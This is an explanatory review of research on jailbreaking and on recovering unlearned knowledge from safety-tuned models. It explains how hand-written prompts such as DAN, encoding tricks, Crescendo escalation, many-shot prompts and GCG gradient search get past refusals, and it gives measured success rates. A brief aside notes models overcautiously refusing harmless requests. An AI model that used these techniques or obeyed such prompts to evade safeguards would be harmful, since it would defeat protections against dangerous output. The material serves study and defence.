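# Jailbreaks and recovery attacks on safety-tuned generative models

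## What safety tuning suppresses, and two kinds of attack on it

A generative model is a program that produces text or pictures on request. Developers train these models to withhold some of what they could produce, such as help with making weapons or pictures that copy a particular artist. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the withheld output anyway. A recovery attack tries to bring back knowledge, a skill or a visual concept that the developer tried to delete from a finished model. Both became subjects of research after chatbots and image generators reached the general public in 2022. They are easy to confuse because it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge to do so.

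### From pretraining to safety tuning

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its abilities this way. Instruction tuning then uses examples to teach it to carry out requests. Because the model will now attempt any task it can do, developers add safety tuning, which is any training after pretraining meant to stop the model from producing certain outputs. Image generators are trained similarly. Pretraining on captioned pictures teaches them to draw whatever the captions name, and the developer decides afterwards what they should not draw.

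Some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls filtering pretraining data promising, more so against complex abilities such as assistance with weapons than against simple ones such as writing offensive text. But the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of catching everything, and much of the material has legitimate uses. A model that is good at programming, for example, is useful to customers but also to people who break into computer systems. So the model usually learns more than its developer wants it to show, and safety tuning has to suppress the rest.

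Safety tuning can stop a model from answering a request either by training it to refuse or by removing its ability to answer. The user gets no answer in either case, but the difference matters when an attack bypasses the refusal, because a model that still has the ability can then answer.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline unsafe requests but does not train it to forget what it knows. In its simplest form, the developer collects unsafe requests, writes a polite refusal for each, and trains the model to imitate the refusals while still answering safe requests as before. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

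Unlearning tries to remove abilities from a trained model, so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or skills. Researchers first proposed it for privacy and copyright (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, 2024) and later applied it to hazardous knowledge. The developer prepares a forget set of data whose influence should be removed and a retain set of data whose influence should stay. For a biology model, the forget set might contain papers on dangerous pathogens and the retain set ordinary biology. One simple method reverses the training updates on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while training normally on the retain set. Another, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text and keeps them steady for everything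 else.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional gold standard for unlearning, which is that the model should be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a more exact criterion, under which the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and a model had learned that year instead. After unlearning, the weights should carry no trace of whether the correct year was 1948 or 1949. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes testing whether restoring the ability takes about as many resources as creating it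 in a model that never had it.

These standards are not quite the same. A model could lose every document in the forget set and still work out the forbidden answer from what it kept. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard this problem as fundamental in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They think unlearning is much better suited to deleting a named person's data than to controlling what a model can do. Their reason, which seems a good one, is that the data can be listed, whereas an ability can have many sources.

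Concept erasure is unlearning applied to an image generator so that it no longer produces a given object, style or kind of content. As with other unlearning, it may not remove what it targets. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that the best-known erasure techniques only break the link between a concept and the words used to prompt it, leaving the concept itself in the model.

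### One direction for refusal

A model's refusal to answer a question is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help in making weapons. They removed the answer options, put each question to two small open models several times, and recorded how often the models refused. When they asked the same questions with the options restored, the models almost never refused. They also chose the right letter about as often on questions they had mostly refused as on questions they had never refused. The result doesn't show how much practical help the models could have given, because picking one of four options is easier than writing a useful answer.

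*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of where refusal is located inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers suspect that models encode concepts as directions in that space. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the difference that worked best on separate validation examples.

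Suppose a model represents each input with just two numbers, and that harmful instructions average (5, 2) while harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which points along the first axis. Removing that direction sets the first number to zero for every input, so (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The second number, which might encode the subject of the request, doesn't change.

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models stop refusing most of the 100 harmful instructions in a standard test. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. A small edit to the weights can make the removal permanent, with little effect on anything else. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the edit and 79.8% after it. However,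 scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently across models, perhaps because some of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

This is strong evidence that refusal training left these models' abilities intact. If the training had damaged their knowledge, removing one direction could not have restored fluent, harmful answers. But "single" is an overstatement. On one benchmark, the edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of requests without its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) and only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues also concede that they do not know what the direction means. It might represent harm or danger as much as refusal, and larger proprietary models might work differently.

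Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model couldn't do. The directions differed, and some were nearly at right angles to each other. Strengthening any one of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of all requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Removing the safety direction eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30 to 50% of other refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness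 of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful. These results don't remove the weakness that the original finding showed in refusal training, because the directions that control refusal are still separate from the model's knowledge.

Refusal is also shallow in the reply itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-tuned models with their untuned originals and finds that the tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply, enough to begin an apology. If the reply begins differently, the protection quickly fails. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety tuning of current models this way. Jain and colleagues trained small models on an artificial grammar and checked their conclusions on Llama. They found that safety tuning makes only minimal changes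 to the weights, and that these changes act mostly on inputs the model classifies as unsafe. The model therefore treats an unsafe input as safe if it produces activations like those of a safe one. One of the methods they examined was a form of unlearning, which suggests that the distinction between willingness and ability may be less clear in practice than in the definitions.

### What counts as success

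The two kinds of attack are best distinguished by how one checks that they worked. A harmful-behaviour attack succeeds when the model complies with a request it was trained to refuse, so a person or program must judge compliance. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) submits a modified version of a forbidden request and sorts the outcomes into three groups: the model refuses, it gives an on-topic answer to the original request, or the case is unclear. A reply about bath bombs to a question about bombs counts as unclear. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

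That share depends a good deal on how replies are judged. The simplest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as compliance, even gibberish. Arditi and colleagues therefore kept two scores, one for the absence of refusal phrases and one from a second model that judged whether the reply was harmful. Neither score measures whether the answer is correct, so a model that confidently makes up a false procedure can count as jailbroken. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not grade accuracy either, though the answers often looked accurate to them.

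A recovery attack succeeds when the model regains knowledge, a skill or a concept that was supposedly removed. A judge of compliance can't measure this, so the tester needs questions with known answers. Łucki and colleagues score whichever of the four answer options the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to reply, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for missing knowledge. The tester also needs the original model for comparison, because questions it could never answer can't be used to detect recovery.

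From these scores one can compute the recovered fraction, the accuracy that the attack wins back divided by the accuracy that removal had taken away:

recovered fraction = (attacked − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 60% under attack. Unlearning lowered its accuracy by 40 percentage points and the attack restored 30 of them, so the recovered fraction is 30/40, or 75%.

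Published papers define recovery in several other ways, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same treatment. If the original stays at 70%, the invented model scores 60/70, about 86%, and an attack that achieved nothing would still score 30/70, about 43%. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, report the share of successfully unlearned questions that the attack recovers. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the gain under attack for one unlearning method by the gain for another, which ranks the methods but doesn't show how much either had removed. The gain in points alone is hard to interpret when the models start from different scores, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes. A ten-point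 gain reverses most of the loss if unlearning removed twelve points, but only a quarter of it if unlearning removed forty.

The recovered fraction avoids that problem but can be unreliable in some cases. When unlearning has removed very little, the denominator is small and chance dominates the result. Łucki and colleagues therefore concentrate on the biology questions in WMDP, because the gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller on the cybersecurity questions and the results were noisy. Guessing can also distort the measure. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that unlearning has pushed down to 15% can gain ten points without knowing any answers. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* corrects for this by treating any suppressed score below 25% as 25%. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-MMUnlearning* that a low score after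 unlearning may also mean that the method has damaged the model generally, which is why testers also check performance on material the model was supposed to keep.

Attacks that train the model further are harder to interpret, because the training might teach the missing knowledge afresh. Łucki and colleagues count a recovery only if the attacker leaves the weights unchanged or trains on data that reveal little or nothing about the target. Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two groups that do not help anyone guess each other, retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. Any facts that return in the second group must have been in the weights all along. For image generators, a classifier can check the output. *UNO* (2025) counts how many generated pictures belong to the forgotten class after a fixed amount of retraining, and does the same with a control model that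 never saw the class, to distinguish remembering from learning. The unlearned models produced the forgotten class less often than the control on handwritten digits, but all of them produced it more often than the control on celebrity faces.

A harmful-behaviour attack needs no such control, because nobody claims that the ability has gone. Wei and colleagues explain many jailbreaks by a mismatch in training. Safety training is much narrower than pretraining, so the model can handle kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. The attacker usually adds nothing to what the model can do, though the answer may be new to the person who reads it. With unlearning, the developer does claim that the ability has gone, and a recovery attack tests that claim. Whether the two kinds of attack differ in practice is disputed.

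### Levels of access

The attacks available to an attacker depend on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Wei and colleagues limited themselves to a chat window and could not change the system prompt. An attacker with white-box access can read or change the weights and activations, as anyone who downloads an open model can. Changing the weights or activations, rather than the input, is called tampering. Tampering includes removing the refusal direction, as well as relearning, which is brief further training that brings back knowledge after unlearning. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers an intermediate level of access. The customer supplies training data that changes the weights, but the weights stay on the company's machines.

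Łucki and colleagues assume white-box access and a copy of the original model as well, although RMU's designers set out to stop only black-box attackers. A company that keeps its weights private could fairly object that its customers have neither. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly holds that suppression is worth having even if it only makes an ability harder to restore, particularly in a closed model. But white-box tests can settle whether the knowledge is gone, which black-box tests cannot do because nobody can try every prompt. Even after a hundred failed jailbreaks, a prompt that works may still exist.

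Most people who attack a commercial model can change only the prompt. Prompt attacks come in three families: those people write by hand, those a program finds by following gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would alter the output), and those that genetic algorithms or other language models produce by trial and error.

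## Prompts written by hand, from 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. One of the most widely shared, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, told ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules, and repeated the point at length. The user then asked the character the forbidden question. This required no technical training or special access, and most of the people who tried it were amateurs.

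For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Sorting the prompts by similarity of wording produced 131 groups. The earliest prompt in the DAN group dates from 8 January 2023. In later groups, users claimed that the model was running in a special developer mode, for example, or placed the request inside an imaginary world. The prompts grew longer as OpenAI updated ChatGPT, although length made no statistically significant difference to whether they worked. Some Discord users asked readers not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection.

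Shen and colleagues then tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups, on six models. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and its more capable successor, GPT-4.

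The average overstates how well the typical prompt worked, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying when asked directly but only 90% with the jailbreaks, some of which had it play a character with no interest in politics. Questions about illegal activity are a fairer test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them when asked directly. It answered 52% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

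### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for these successes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid unsafe replies. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would conflict with the first two.

A prompt might tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys. A refusal is then unlikely, because in the pretraining data an agreement is rarely followed by a refusal in the next sentence. This attack exploits the shallowness of safety tuning. Other prompts forbid the usual phrases of an apology, which makes it hard for the model to start a refusal. The DAN prompt combined detailed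 instructions about the character the model was to play with a demand that it begin each answer with the character's name.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by changing it. GPT-4 complied with 22% of forbidden requests with the agreeable opening, but with only 6% when a neutral greeting was used instead. It complied with 25% when the prompt banned refusal phrases, and with none when the prompt reversed those rules.

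Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is the gap between broad pretraining and narrow safety training. ROT13, for example, is a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cake" becomes "pnxr". A model that has seen enough ROT13 can read a request written in it, but its safety training probably contained no refusals of coded requests. For this reason, the jailbreak classification in *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2026 conference paper by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, puts rare languages, unusual alphabets and deliberate misspellings in the same family as codes.

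To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about from their red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures. The researchers read and labelled every reply themselves.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with no jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
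| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Request and reply in Base64, a standard encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of techniques for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

With only 32 requests, each one moves a score by about three percentage points, and some of the methods might have suited this set by luck. So they repeated the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests that they had not looked at beforehand. The best combinations reached 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude, close to the original scores. The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to a real attacker, who can keep trying until something works.

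Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. They say GPT-4 builds on OpenAI's InstructGPT method, in which even the stage that teaches safety penalises a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, so safety has to compete with another objective at any size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with scale, because safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-3.5 mostly could not read Base64, and 91% of its replies to encoded requests were unclear, but GPT-4 could read it and often complied. The paper concludes that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a dangerous request written in it.

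This is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models differed in safety training as well as ability, and the popular role-play prompt in the table worked better on GPT-3.5 (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%). The researchers acknowledge that their support for both explanations is indirect, since they couldn't inspect either company's training data.

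### Persuasion and gradual conversations

Some users found that they could talk a model into granting requests it would otherwise refuse. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a 2025 overview of red-teaming, describes how Zeng and colleagues turned this into a method in 2024 by drawing up a taxonomy of persuasion and having a language model rewrite forbidden requests to sound more convincing. Giarrusso and colleagues count 40 techniques in that taxonomy, and their own list includes appeals to expert authority, false urgency and claims that the model has helped before. They think these techniques work because models learn habits of influence and negotiation from enormous amounts of human dialogue. Competing objectives could also explain it, since a helpful assistant should normally grant a request that comes with a good reason.

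Another approach spreads the request over several turns. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, call their version Crescendo. The attack opens with an innocent question related to the forbidden task. Each later message refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for slightly more, so the user hardly has to mention the task. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small favour makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, particularly text they wrote themselves.

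Russinovich and colleagues tested this explanation with a mild task, getting the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked for a short history of English swearing, then a short history of one swear word, then a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually opened a refusal. The second request had a 36.2% chance of compliance on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 99.9% chance after the other two, but only 17.3% if the first was skipped. When the last message named the word instead of calling it "it", the chance fell below 1%, although the request meant the same thing. The differences are large, but this is one example on one model, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure of compliance.

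Russinovich and colleagues also automated Crescendo by having GPT-4 write each message. If the target refused, the program deleted that exchange and tried another wording. They ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful requests and compared it with four other attacks, using GPT-4 as the judge. On GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of Crescendo's runs succeeded, against 40.0% for the best of the other attacks. On Google's Gemini Pro, the averages were 82.6% and 42.4%. Counting a request as a success if any of its ten runs succeeded raises Crescendo's scores to 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, which shows how much an attack success rate can depend on the number of tries. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking, one of the four, is only approximate because its developers had released no code and Russinovich and colleagues had to rebuild it with different examples.

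Crescendo requires a model that keeps the earlier conversation in context, as almost every chat assistant does. *THRD* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, lists later versions that search many possible conversations at once, disguise the request as a reasoning problem, or divide the planning among several models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adapts Crescendo to models that have undergone unlearning, ending the conversation with a multiple-choice question from WMDP.

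### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking also relies on a long context, but the attacker invents the conversation. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put the real question at the end. The attack became practical during 2023, when the amount of text a model could take in at once grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as ten million. On Claude 2.0, five examples failed to elicit harmful answers, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models give malign answers to a personality questionnaire. The basic attack requires the developer API, since ordinary chat windows do not let users insert a false history.

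Anil and colleagues attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. People use this for ordinary purposes, such as showing a model a few correctly formatted addresses before asking it to format a new one. The probability of a harmful answer follows the same kind of curve as success on harmless tasks. If *P* is the probability of a particular harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples, then on average

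−log *P* = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *C* measures how unlikely the answer is at first, α how quickly the examples change that, and *K* the part that no number of examples removes. If we use natural logarithms and invented values of 8 for *C*, 0.5 for α and zero for *K*, *P* is about 0.03% with one example, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α and so needed fewer examples. Varied examples worked even when none of them concerned the subject of the final question. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude help with deception, but examples from every harmful category except deception did. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know enough about a subject to write sample answers on it. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples might work as a universal jailbreak. They also warn that it may be hard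 to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour from examples without making it worse at learning useful tasks from them.

### What the different types share

Jailbreaks that look very different, such as role-play prompts and coded requests, may have similar effects inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined 25 types of jailbreak on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they recorded the model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. The average difference gave a direction for that type, much as Arditi and colleagues had computed one for refusal. The directions for most types were moderately similar.

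Ball and colleagues then took successful jailbreaks and subtracted one of these directions from the activations while the model replied. A direction from one type of jailbreak usually blocked the other types too. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every direction on every model, and often to zero. Subtracting random directions of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. The result held even for gibberish strings found by computer search, so it doesn't depend on the jailbreak making sense to a person.

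The shared effect is less clear. In most of the models, the activations suggested that successful jailbreaks made harmful requests seem less harmful, but more effective jailbreaks did not reliably produce a larger reduction. Ball and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zou and others in which a jailbroken model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simpler possibility is that all the directions point away from refusal, so subtracting any of them pushes the model back towards it. That would fit Arditi and colleagues' result, and it would allow some jailbreaks to disguise the harm while others suppress only the refusal. Many-shot prompts may fit the same pattern. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) finds that harmful examples move the model's representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal.

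### Patches, reminders and further training

Developers first responded to the prompts they already knew about. Shen and colleagues tested their collection on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate of the main groups of prompts was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. The November version refused even to add one and one if the question came inside a known jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had added a way to detect the prompts themselves. Lightly rewording the prompts restored much of their effectiveness. Without a jailbreak, the model answered nearly the same share of forbidden questions as before, so the update had probably not made it more likely to refuse questions on those subjects.

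Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and each of the 32 harmful requests succeeded with at least one other method. The training blocked one technique without fixing the mismatch between safety and ability.

Reminders in the prompt require no training and can be effective. Anil and colleagues added warnings before and after a many-shot prompt with 205 examples, which reduced its success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful for legitimate requests.

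A reminder can fail because it is only more text, and the attacker's text competes with it. It works best when the model can recognise what it has been warned about, which is hard when a conversation escalates gradually and each message looks innocent. The public chat services that Russinovich and colleagues attacked by hand already had safety instructions in their system prompts, yet the Crescendo attack succeeded on nearly every task within four attempts.

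Anil and colleagues found that more safety training mostly postponed the problem. Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the outset, but it did not reduce the rate at which examples made them more likely. In the invented case above, this is like doubling *C* from 8 to 16 and leaving α unchanged. The attacker then needs 256 examples to reach 37%, where 64 were enough before. They also trained models specifically to resist many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and got the same result when they tested those models on longer prompts.

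Delaying the jailbreak until the prompt contains more examples could be enough if the model accepts only short inputs, but adding another jailbreak to the examples reduces the number required. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), its shorter account of the research, Anthropic rejected a strict limit on length because customers would lose the benefits of long inputs. It reported more success with checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model, an early step towards the separate safety classifiers that companies adopted later.

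### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies find that the old techniques still work on newer open models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the many-shot curve on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *PANDAS* (2025) tested models of about that size and found that adding examples sometimes stopped helping, possibly because small models keep track of long inputs less well or because developers had trained them against many-shot prompts of particular lengths. Even so, an improved version of the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on Llama 3.1 with 64 examples.

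The explanation of many-shot jailbreaking has also become less certain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that length mattered most. Repeated examples or random filler text could also weaken refusals. In-context learning cannot fully explain this, because filler contains no bad behaviour to imitate. Safety training may cover very long inputs poorly, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation.

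Attacks that build up gradually over a conversation have often succeeded against at least one newer defence. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model, and an automatic judge scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful. The judge's scores sometimes didn't match the researchers' own definition of success, so they ran a handful of attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

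People with little experience can still contribute a wide range of attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, an Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters, and collected 1,364 conversations with an average of about three adversarial messages each. The students' tasks included getting the model to make biased statements and to reveal a hidden word protected by instructions in its system prompt. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, including role-play, persuasion and encoding, and labelled the combinations used in each conversation. They argue that many defences check for harmful subjects, so they miss the earlier messages that steer a conversation towards one.

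Small open models are easier to study than commercial assistants, but results from them are a poor guide to how often the same prompts would succeed on the strongest systems of 2026. Those systems have had more safety training and usually run behind separate classifiers, but they are also better at reading codes and learning from examples, which made some of these attacks more effective on larger models.

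## Searching for prompts with gradients, from 2023

People found the jailbreaks described so far by trial and error. A program can automate the search if it can calculate which changes to a prompt would help. This is fairly easy for images because pixels are numbers, and the gradient shows how making a pixel very slightly brighter would change a model's output. The program adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. The resulting image can fool a classifier while looking unchanged to a person.

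Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Trying every string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 810 quadrillion strings of just four tokens. An attacker with white-box access could instead adjust the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But the adjusted numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, and public chatbots accept only text.

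### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to use gradients on text anyway. They targeted a model that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four categories. Such a model can represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0, so replacing a character moves the 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues treated these entries as if they could take values between 0 and 1. They then calculated how a tiny change in each entry would affect the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gets the answer wrong.

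This gives a slope for every possible character at every position. The estimated effect of a swap is the slope for the new character minus the slope for the old one. For example, an alphabet of three letters, A, B and C, might have slopes of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.9 at a position where the text currently has a B. Changing the B to A should raise the loss by about 0.3, and changing it to C should lower it by about 1.0. One run of the model forwards and one backwards provides the estimates for all possible swaps, so the program doesn't have to test each one separately.

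Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for character changes that would raise a classifier's loss. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When the program could change up to a tenth of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

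*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of estimate to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. Its program added a few "trigger" tokens to a question and improved them one position at a time. At each step it used the gradient to shortlist replacements, ran the model on each one, and kept the best. Running the model was important because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a change as large as swapping a whole token.

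A string could control a model effectively even if it meant nothing to a person. To test whether a film review was favourable, the best prompt the program found for one model added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, along with a blank for the model to fill in. This prompt classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt that the researchers had written.

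### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) applied this search to safety-tuned models. Its algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens after the unchanged forbidden request and keeps altering the string until the model complies.

The search needs a score to improve. Zou and colleagues used the likelihood that the model would open its reply by agreeing and repeating the request. As with the agreeable openings in handwritten prompts, a model that has begun this way will probably carry on. They did not target one particular harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the model might be more likely to give a different one. Targeting the word "Sure" alone would not be enough, because a string that told the model to forget the question and tell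 a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target opening:

loss = −log *P*(target opening | request and added string)

*P* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the opening, each given everything before it. The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely.

For a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to decline requests for limericks. The target opening is "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat", and the added string has four tokens. The chatbot gives the target opening with probability 0.02, so the loss is 3.91, using natural logarithms. One round of GCG then goes as follows.

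1. The program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector of each of the four tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this produces 120,000 slopes.
2. At each position it shortlists the replacements whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss. With three candidates at each of the four positions, there are 12 possible single swaps.
3. It runs the chatbot on all 12 altered strings and calculates the exact loss for each. Some will be disappointing. One might reduce the probability of the opening to 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.61.
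4. It keeps the string with the lowest loss. If the best swap raises the probability to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.30. The program discards the other 11 strings and starts the next round from this one.

The method is greedy because it always takes the best swap available, even if a worse one would lead to a better string later. In the original experiments, the string had 20 tokens and the shortlist had 256 candidates per position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. The program tested a random 512 of them in each round and ran for 500 rounds.

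GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it compares swaps at every position, while AutoPrompt chooses one position first and considers replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per round and asked them to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 output an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 57% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 3%. The gap was much smaller when the model only had to make a reasonable attempt at a forbidden request and each request had its own string. In that test, GCG succeeded for 56% of requests and AutoPrompt for 45% on Llama 2, compared with 99% and 95% on Vicuna, an open chat model with weaker safety tuning.

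Researchers have since adapted this kind of search to image generators and to language models that have undergone unlearning.

### One string for many requests and models

If a string works for only one request, the attacker has to run the whole search again for the next. Zou and colleagues wanted a universal jailbreak, so they optimised a single string over 25 requests. The program starts with one request and adds the next only when the current string works on all the earlier ones. It compares swaps by their total loss across these requests. A swap that lowers the loss by 1.0 on one request but raises it by 0.3 on another changes the total by −0.7, so it ranks below a swap that lowers both by 0.4, which changes the total by −0.8. This favours strings that have a similar effect whatever the request is about.

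On Llama 2, the resulting string worked for 84% of 100 new requests, while the best string from AutoPrompt worked for 35%. This single string also did better than using GCG to find a separate string for each request, which worked for 56%.

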